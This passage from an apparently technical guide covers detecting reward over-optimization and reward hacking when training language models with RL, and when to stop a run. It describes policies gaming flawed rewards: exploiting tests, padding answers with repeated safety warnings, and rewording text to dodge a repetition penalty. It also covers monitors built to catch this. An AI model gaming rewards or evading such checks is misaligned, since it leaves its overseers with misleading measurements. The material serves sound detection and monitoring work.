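Responses often grow longer in healthy runs, which contradicts the argument's unstated assumption that signs of degenerate text are rare in such runs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example, and some researchers treat the growth as a good sign. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* interprets faster growth under its new method as a sign of greater capability. With a 7-billion-parameter model, validation responses averaged 3,940 tokens under the new method and 2,611 under the method it was meant to improve on. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757.

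The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show how hard it is to tell which alarms are false. The last column gives the change in overall quality from the original model to the final policy, on a scale of 1 to 7, as judged by strong language models that did not see the rubric.

| Run | Growth in length | Reference panel's rubric score at the end | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
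| Medical, weak verifier | 4.1 times | Past its peak | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong verifier | 2.8 times | At or near its highest | −0.95 |
| Science, weak verifier | 2.4 times | Past its peak | −1.65 |
| Science, strong verifier | 1.6 times | At or near its highest | −0.31 |

If the panel's rubric score is the gold reward, growth in length gives false alarms in both runs with the strong verifier. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch the science run with the weak verifier, where length grew 2.4 times, also flags the medical run with the strong verifier, where it grew 2.8 times. If the comparison without the rubric is the gold reward, none of the runs was healthy, and length growth correctly flagged all four.

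Some evidence supports the second reading. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Under these rubrics, the policy came to write longer answers that made more claims, including more wrong ones. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges working without the rubric found the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. But the judges had instructions to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors, and to score conciseness separately, so their verdict was not independent of length. A sign's false-alarm rate depends on how the developer defines quality.

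Other signs can also give false alarms. Diversity falls in most successful runs, so a threshold on entropy or distinct n-grams will flag many of them. Truncation can come from a tight length limit, and StepFun's training stayed stable even with a fifth of responses cut off.

An alarm may also point to a real fault unrelated to reward hacking. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes responses that kept getting longer without any gain in reward. It attributes this to an interaction between a KL penalty in the reward and a training system in which sampling and updating overlap. The alarm was useful for a developer who only wants to know that something is broken, but it would have been misleading as evidence of over-optimization, and a new reward model would not have fixed the problem.

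### Which signs came early

The table sorts the clearest cases by when the sign appeared.

| Sign | Run | What went wrong | When the sign appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length jumps to 3 or 4 times its starting value | Mathematics, 4 billion parameters (*Beyond Precision*) | Training collapse | About 190 steps before |
| Length falls from 511 tokens to 46 | Training on one harmful example | Accuracy falls on several tests | Before, by an unstated number of steps |
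| Length explodes, text becomes pure repetition | Mathematics with pressure to be brief | Accuracy falls to zero | With the damage |
| Repetition and truncation jump | On-policy distillation (Luo and colleagues) | Accuracy falls sharply | With the damage |
| Longer responses, lower perplexity | Chat model (Zheng and colleagues) | Over-optimization | With the damage |
| Templates, truncation, low entropy | Medical and science rubrics (Yang and colleagues) | Over-optimization | Reported only after the peak |
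| Overuse of "goblin" | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Reward favoured a surface feature | Noticed after release |

In the harmful-example run, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a single bad demonstration for 58 steps. Most of the drop in response length came in the first 20 steps, as the policy replaced its reasoning with bare answers, and accuracy declined afterwards. The paper recommends length as an early indicator of collapse. However, the case is extreme, and developers usually worry about responses getting longer rather than shorter.

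In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, the training runs with pressure to be brief broke down when average output length had fallen to about 62% of its starting value, at step 355 for one model and step 455 for the other. Length had been falling before then, but the training was meant to reduce it. A developer could use the 62% figure as a limit in a similar run, though it comes from only two models.

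Both signs that clearly came before the damage involve length, and neither comes from a run in which a gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The table therefore contains no text sign with a measured lead for over-optimization in this strict sense. This may be because hardly anyone has logged text measures and a gold reward at the same frequency through the peak.

Measurements from inside the model have been more reliable. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the probability that a search agent gave to correct responses declined slowly from step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising and the gradients looked stable. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with exploitable tests and probed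 whether the models could predict which wrong solutions the tests would accept. While visible hacks were still rare, the probe score predicted when hacking would take hold and how severe it would be. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, within single responses, signals of hacking often appeared in the model's activations before they appeared in its output.

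A simple calculation suggests why text comes late. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, and cites earlier evidence that the initial frequency of hacking helps to predict it. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a hack by a constant $g$. If the initial frequency is $p_0$, the onset comes after

$$t = \frac{\log\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}{\log g}$$

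steps. With $g = 1.05$ and one hack in a thousand responses at the start, that is about 142 steps. Someone who reads 20 responses has an 18% chance of seeing a hack when the rate is 1%, and an 88% chance when it is 10%. But at 10%, the onset is only 45 steps away. In real runs the growth rate changes as training proceeds, so the exact numbers mean little, but for most of the time before the onset there is very little in the text to find.

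Published lead times also depend partly on how a study defines the start of the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues placed the onset where the proxy reward had pulled away from the score without the bonus and the shortcut had also become common among top-scoring responses. Across the 12 combinations of thresholds they tried, the onset ranged from step 91 to step 95 for the medical run with the word bonus, but from step 301 to step 443 for the three-part format. A sign that appeared at step 350 of the three-part run would have been 49 steps late measured against the earliest onset and 93 steps early measured against the latest.

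A detection dated before the onset may not have been possible at that date. In the same experiments, the language model that read samples placed the start of self-praise at step 332, well before the reference onset at step 478. But its rule required support from later checkpoints, so it could not have identified the start at step 332.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a sign that appears in time may be wrong too often to act on. Imagine 100 training runs, of which 20 become over-optimized. A text sign goes off in 14 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 healthy ones:

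| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Healthy | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The precision is 14 out of 30, or 47%, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. A rule that never raised an alarm would classify 80 of the 100 runs correctly, while this one classifies 78 correctly. Still, an alarm raises the chance of over-optimization from 20% to 47%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 9%. An alarm is therefore enough reason to do a more expensive test, such as having people rate a sample of answers, but a poor reason to discard the run.

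Precision also depends on how common the failure is. This sign appears in 70% of over-optimized runs and 20% of healthy ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of over-optimization by 3.5. If half of all runs go wrong, as they might with a new and untested reward model, the precision is 78%, but it falls to 16% if only one run in 20 does. The alarm is therefore much less useful to a team with a well-tested recipe than to a team that is just starting out.

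Correct alarms may also come too late to serve as early warnings. If only 7 of the 14 correct alarms come before the gold reward peaks, then only 7 of all 30 alarms, or 23%, are early warnings.

Requiring two signs at once can help, but only if they tend to give wrong results in different runs. If a second sign had the same rates as the first and erred independently of it, both would appear in about 10 of the over-optimized runs and 3 of the healthy ones, raising precision to about 75% and lowering recall to 49%. Repetition, truncation and length are far from independent, since a loop that runs to the length limit raises all three. Requiring both repetition and truncation may therefore be hardly more reliable than requiring repetition alone. Combining a text sign with a fall in scores on held-out problems is more promising.

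Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate and a developer applies it to 50 independent samples during a run, about 39% of healthy runs will trigger at least one false alarm. Keeping that figure to 20% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.45% per check.

No published study appears to have measured these rates for text signs across many real training runs. Wang counted false alarms for a rule that detects collapse from rewards rather than text. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared detectors on six runs in which they had planted biases, and left out the two runs in which no hacking emerged, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate for healthy runs. Three detections in six runs is compatible with a true recall from about 12% to 88%. Even in the imaginary set of 100 runs, 14 alarms in 20 over-optimized runs would give a 95% interval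 for recall of about 48% to 85%.

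## Choosing when to stop a run

An alarm that is right about half the time is a reason to act. A developer can end the run, read samples, return to an earlier checkpoint, or change the settings and continue. The best choice depends on what caused the warning and which checkpoints still exist.

### Four ways to respond

Reading samples takes little effort and should nearly always come first. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practical guide to monitoring GRPO, recommends reading the model's responses on a regular schedule, and especially when a metric looks odd. Putting responses from the current policy, an earlier checkpoint and the reference model side by side makes shared phrases and templates easier to spot.

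If training collapses, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, because further training would start from damaged weights. The developer should also restore the optimizer's state. Common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and averages from the bad steps would otherwise affect the next updates. Going back may not be enough, since training in Lin and colleagues' chat-model runs tended to collapse again 10 to 20 iterations later.

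A change of settings has to match the cause of the problem. A lower learning rate can prevent a collapse, as the length-triggered schedule in *Beyond Precision* did, but it only slows over-optimization, because the reward is still flawed. Stopping at a different step would not have helped with the problem Bai and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized these policies for harmlessness and under-optimized them for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

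Ending the run makes sense when true quality has clearly peaked and the developer can't improve the reward. The developer then keeps the best checkpoint, which is usually not the last one. Verma advises keeping only two checkpoints on the training disk, since a full disk can crash a run, and copying checkpoints to separate storage. Without the copies, if a program saves every 50 steps and keeps only the latest two checkpoints, the best one will already have been deleted when an alarm is raised 150 steps after the peak.

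### Stopping when a held-out score falls

The most direct rule is to measure the gold reward at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. Because the scores are noisy, the developer also has to decide how much of a decline should end the run. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending the run after two consecutive declines. They designed the rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs. When the rule ends a job, the system keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to other jobs.

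They tested the rule in a simulation with 200 fine-tuning jobs on 64 GPUs. About 80% of the jobs used RL from human feedback. In 60% of these RL jobs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose to the end with some noise. With evaluations after every 15% of a job, the results were:

| Rule | Stopped jobs that were really over-optimized | Over-optimized jobs stopped | Planned compute saved |
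|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in the held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 9.9% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 3.2% |
| Stop every RL job at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 31.7% |

The first column of figures is precision. The loss rule had the same precision as stopping every RL job, so a plateau in the loss was no help in detecting over-optimization. In separate tests that varied the noise in the held-out score, the loss rule's precision was mostly about 52%, while EvalStop's fell from 100% with almost no noise to 81% with the most noise.

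Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.5% for EvalStop, but they seem to include other kinds of fine-tuning jobs among the healthy runs. A rule that stops every RL job would stop all the healthy ones, yet they give its false-positive rate as 64.5%, which suggests that only 64.5% of the healthy runs were RL jobs. If so, EvalStop wrongly stopped at most 2.3% of healthy RL jobs (1.5 / 64.5), which is still low.

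The savings depend heavily on how often the system evaluates a job. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while evaluating every 30% saved only 0.7%. A job that peaks at 60% and is evaluated at 30%, 60% and 90% shows only one decline, at 90%, when it is nearly over. The results for different intervals don't include precision, so some of the 24.1% may have come from stopping healthy jobs by mistake.

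The simulated healthy runs also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because their scores keep rising to the end. Real scores often level off. If a score is flat and its errors are independent, any three consecutive measurements have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over ten measurements, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 77%. Stopping on such a sequence does little harm if the run has finished improving, since the best checkpoint is kept, but it does more if the run would have started improving again. Requiring the score to fall below its best value by more than the measurement error would prevent many of these false stops. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

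### Using a second reward model

Human ratings at every checkpoint are slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other only to score its outputs. In every case, for policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that improvements in the training reward stopped carrying over to the second model's score at about 150,000 training samples.

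Quality can still be rising when a gap opens between the scores. Suppose both models score the policy at 2.0, and after more training the first gives it 3.0 and the second 2.6. The first score exaggerates the improvement, but the second suggests the policy is still getting better. A developer who uses this method should therefore stop when the second score peaks, not when the gap first appears.

Splitting the data leaves each reward model with only half of the comparisons to learn from, and Gao and colleagues found that less data leads to more over-optimization. The two models may also have the same flaws. If the labellers for both halves preferred confident answers, even wrong ones, both scores would rise as the policy became more confidently wrong. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence of quality,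 although disagreement is good evidence of over-optimization. More recent experiments, such as Yang and colleagues' work with medical rubrics, use a stronger model as the second judge instead.

### Counting outliers inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* turns the Mahalanobis distance into a warning for a whole run. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and learns to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. If these numbers are roughly normally distributed for responses from before RL, the squared distance follows a known distribution, the chi-squared. The detector flags any response whose distance would be exceeded by fewer than 1% of responses from before RL. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, is the share of current responses that it flags:

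$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[P(\chi^2_k > D_i^2) < 0.01\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $k is how many numbers represent each one, and $D_i$ is the distance of response $i$. With $k = 128$, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 128, and the detector flags any response whose squared distance is above about 168. If the policy's responses hadn't changed, MOP would be about 1%.

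In the experiments, MOP stayed low early in RL and rose sharply later in the runs where hacking appeared. With Llama2-7B, early stopping based on MOP gave better results than training on the standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. This is direct evidence, though from a single model, that such a detector can improve the final policy.

MOP works only with InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers did not reliably match the hacked responses, so a developer can't just add the detector to an existing setup. Responses counted as hacked if GPT-4 had labelled them severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic, so a good test for severe repetition might have caught some of them too.

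### A stopping rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no gold reward during training. They studied small decision problems in which a policy can be written as a vector $\eta$ that lists how often it takes each action in each situation. The reward is a vector of values for the same actions and situations, and a policy's total reward $J$ is the dot product of the two. The proxy's error can then be measured as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At 0°, both rank all policies identically.

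If the angle is at most $\theta$, the rule is to stop at the first policy $i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's reward vector, without any part that makes no difference to how policies rank. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

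The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. If the policy moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward, this gain is $\cos(\varphi)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$. In the worst case, the true reward lies at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement, so it starts to fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently once $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Early in training, the policy can move straight toward higher proxy reward. Later it reaches limits, for example when it already takes an action every time and can't take it more often. It then has to turn, so the gain per unit of change shrinks.

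A run should stop earlier when the developer trusts the reward less, which corresponds to a larger $\theta$. With $\theta$ at 10°, training can continue until the gain falls to 17% of its maximum. The cutoff rises to 50% at 30° and 87% at 60°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. The rule prevented this fall in every case, but the policies lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Most of the experiments would have had no fall anyway, so the rule often reduced the reward unnecessarily.

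The guarantee also depends on knowing the angle $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the protection can fail completely. The researchers suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgments and $\eta$ from samples, but the estimates may be noisy and expensive. For a language model, a "situation" is a prompt plus everything written so far, and there are too many of these to list. The rule is more useful as an argument for stopping early when the reward is doubtful than as a procedure for real runs.

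### Limits on KL, entropy and text

A KL budget is much easier to apply, since the developer stops when the policy reaches a set distance from the reference model. But a good budget has to come from an earlier run with a similar reward model, response length and KL estimator, so the developer has nothing to base it on for the first run with a new reward model. Lambert mentions that a very large KL can also point to a bug or a broken model.

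Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5 as a starting point. Developers who use this number need to know whether it is measured per token or over the whole response. Over a 1,000-token response, 0.5 nats per token adds up to 500 nats, while a total of 0.5 nats would leave the policy almost unchanged.

Limits on the text measurements should also come from successful runs of the same recipe. It is best to choose them before training begins, as Verma advises, because a bad reading is easy to excuse while the reward is still rising.

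Standard training software supplies some of these measurements. von Csefalvay describes the logs of the GRPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library:

| Logged quantity | Use |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Shows progress on the proxy |
| Standard deviation of reward | Shows whether responses still differ enough in reward for the policy to learn |
| Mean length, and mean length of finished responses | A large gap shows that many responses reach the limit |
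| `completions/clipped_ratio` | The truncation rate |
| `clip_ratio` measures | How often clipping limits an update |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty per token |
| KL | Drift from the reference model, logged only if the KL penalty is switched on |

The list has no measure of repetition or of diversity in wording, so developers have to add those. Developers who train without a KL penalty must also compute KL separately, by scoring some rollouts with the reference model.

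von Csefalvay considers the standard deviation of reward the most important of these quantities. When it is close to zero, there is little left to learn, so the developer should change the prompts or stop, even if the text looks fine. He also says that a strong trend in length almost always indicates reward hacking, which goes too far given how much R1-Zero improved as its responses grew.

Verma recommends intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. He describes runs that look stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapse, and he attributes the collapse to keeping the learning rate constant while entropy falls. He suggests reducing the learning rate over time and stopping if entropy reaches the floor. Von Csefalvay's example code warns at an entropy of 1.0, ten times Verma's threshold.

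Neither number works for every run, as earlier results show. In *Revisiting Entropy*, a model trained on 616 similar problems ended with an entropy of 0.024 and more than twice its original accuracy. Verma's floor would have interrupted that run. In Yang and colleagues' science run, entropy averaged 0.295 while the gold score was well below its peak, so the same floor would probably have missed the decline. A threshold of 1.0 would have flagged both runs, so it could not have distinguished them.

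### Going back and restoring exploration

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, use entropy together with reward, and respond to an alarm with a rollback instead of ending the run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions by searching the web and examining images. Let $H_1$ and $s_1$ be the average entropy and answer score over one window of updates, and $H_2$ and $s_2$ the averages over the next window. The alarm goes off when both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

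$$H_2 \le H_1 - \epsilon, \qquad s_1 - \delta \le s_2 \le s_1 + \delta$$

When entropy falls by at least $\epsilon$ from one window to the next while the score changes by no more than $\delta$, the training program restores the policy and optimizer from before the fall, increases the entropy bonus, and lowers the learning rate by a quarter.

In the main experiment, the researchers restarted from step 20 with two settings changed. Entropy eventually recovered, KL grew more slowly than in the original continuation, and the validation score ended higher. Rollouts took an average of 25 minutes per step after the first five steps, so abandoning an unproductive run quickly saves a lot of time. But this was a single comparison with both settings changed at once, so it's unclear whether both changes were necessary or whether restarting alone would have helped.

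The alarm can't detect ordinary over-optimization because it requires the score to level off, and the proxy reward of an over-optimized policy keeps rising. It could also go off in a run that has learned everything it can, since entropy may be low and the score flat there too. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint helps to distinguish such a run from one the alarm is meant to catch. If the new run does no better, the developer can keep the original result and stop.

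### One run, six checkpoints

These rules can lead to different decisions, as a hypothetical run shows. A developer trains a chat model to answer questions about home repairs, using a rubric as the proxy reward. Every 100 steps, a stronger grader checks whether the model's answers to 500 unseen questions are good enough. Diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct across eight responses to the same question, counting only the first 200 words of each response.

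| Step | Proxy reward | Held-out score | KL (nats) | Truncation | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 54% | 6 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 60% | 14 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 63% | 25 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 62% | 39 | 4% | 1.0% | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 58% | 57 | 9% | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 51% | 80 | 19% | 11.0% | 0.24 |

For a fixed limit, suppose the developer keeps the last checkpoint before the alarm. The rules then lead to these choices:

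| Rule | Alarm at step | Checkpoint kept | Its held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | None | 600 | 51% |
| Two declines in the held-out score | 500 | 300 | 63% |
| KL above 50 nats | 500 | 400 | 62% |
| Truncation above 10% | 600 | 500 | 58% |
| Repetition above 2% | 500 | 400 | 62% |
| Diversity below 0.50 | 300 | 200 | 60% |

An alarm in the style of *Long-MDR* would never have gone off, because the proxy reward rose at every checkpoint.

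The first warning comes at step 300, when diversity falls. The developer reads some samples and finds that the answers are more uniform but still accurate. The held-out score has risen, so training continues. At step 400 the score is one point lower, a difference of only five questions. If 90 answers had changed from good to bad or the reverse, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so the decline could easily be chance. The developer saves the checkpoint and continues training.

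At step 500 the score falls again, to five points below its peak, and repetition and KL both exceed their limits. The developer pauses the run. The reference model repeats itself in only 0.5% of responses to the same questions, so the repetition is new. The proxy reward is still rising, which suggests a fault in the reward rather than unstable updates. The samples show that the cause is the rubric's credit for mentioning safety. Most answers now end with a long list of safety warnings that restate one another.

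The best decision is to stop, return to step 300 and discard the later weights. The held-out scores at steps 300 and 400 are too close to tell apart, but step 300 has lower KL, less repetition and more varied answers. If the choice matters, the developer can ask people to compare the two checkpoints' answers to new questions. The developer also needs new questions for the final quality estimate, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

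If there is time for more training, the developer should change the rubric so that repeated warnings earn no reward, then resume from step 300. Resuming with the old rubric and a lower learning rate would probably produce the same lists more slowly. If the proxy reward had instead fallen from 0.74 to 0.30 at step 500 along with the held-out score, that would suggest training collapse, and the developer could return to step 400, check the gradients and the sampling software, and continue with smaller updates.

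### Why penalizing a sign weakens it

The developer in this example might prefer to penalize repetition directly. This would probably reduce the repetition rate, but it would also make the rate a less useful measure of the policy's state. Lambert quotes the common version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The policy could still earn credit for extra safety warnings by wording each one differently, which would make the answers just as bad without triggering the repetition alarm.

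In the earlier example of 100 imaginary runs, the absence of an alarm lowered the chance of over-optimization from 20% to about 9%. If a penalty makes the alarm go off in only 10% of over-optimized runs and 5% of healthy ones, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to 19%, so a repetition chart that raises no alarm provides almost no reassurance.

The same problem affects less obvious signs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also proposes a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, the quantity behind MOP. Runs with this penalty had consistently low MOP, but the penalty would be expected to lower MOP whether or not the answers improved. In *Long-MDR*, the alarm depends on entropy, and the stronger entropy bonus after a rollback pushes entropy up, so a healthy entropy reading in the resumed run is weaker evidence than it was before the rollback.

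But a penalty can still be worth using, because degenerate text is itself harmful. Loops waste compute and prevent the model from reaching an answer. A penalty that keeps them rare may also prevent the kind of feedback that ruined Luo and colleagues' distillation runs. The distance penalty seems to have improved the answers as well as the measurement. On harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time and the one trained without it 16.3% of the time, and the rest were ties.

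Tai and colleagues' reward deducts 0.1 points for each of several faults, including looping phrases and using up the token limit without a useful result. They sensibly base their alarm on the answer score before these deductions. Von Csefalvay recommends logging each part of a combined reward separately, which would also show how often each penalty applies. If the repetition penalty applies to 1% of responses at step 100 and 8% at step 300, the policy is looping more despite the penalty. If the penalty stops applying but the held-out score keeps falling, the policy may have learned to produce faulty text that the penalty misses, and the developer should read the samples again.
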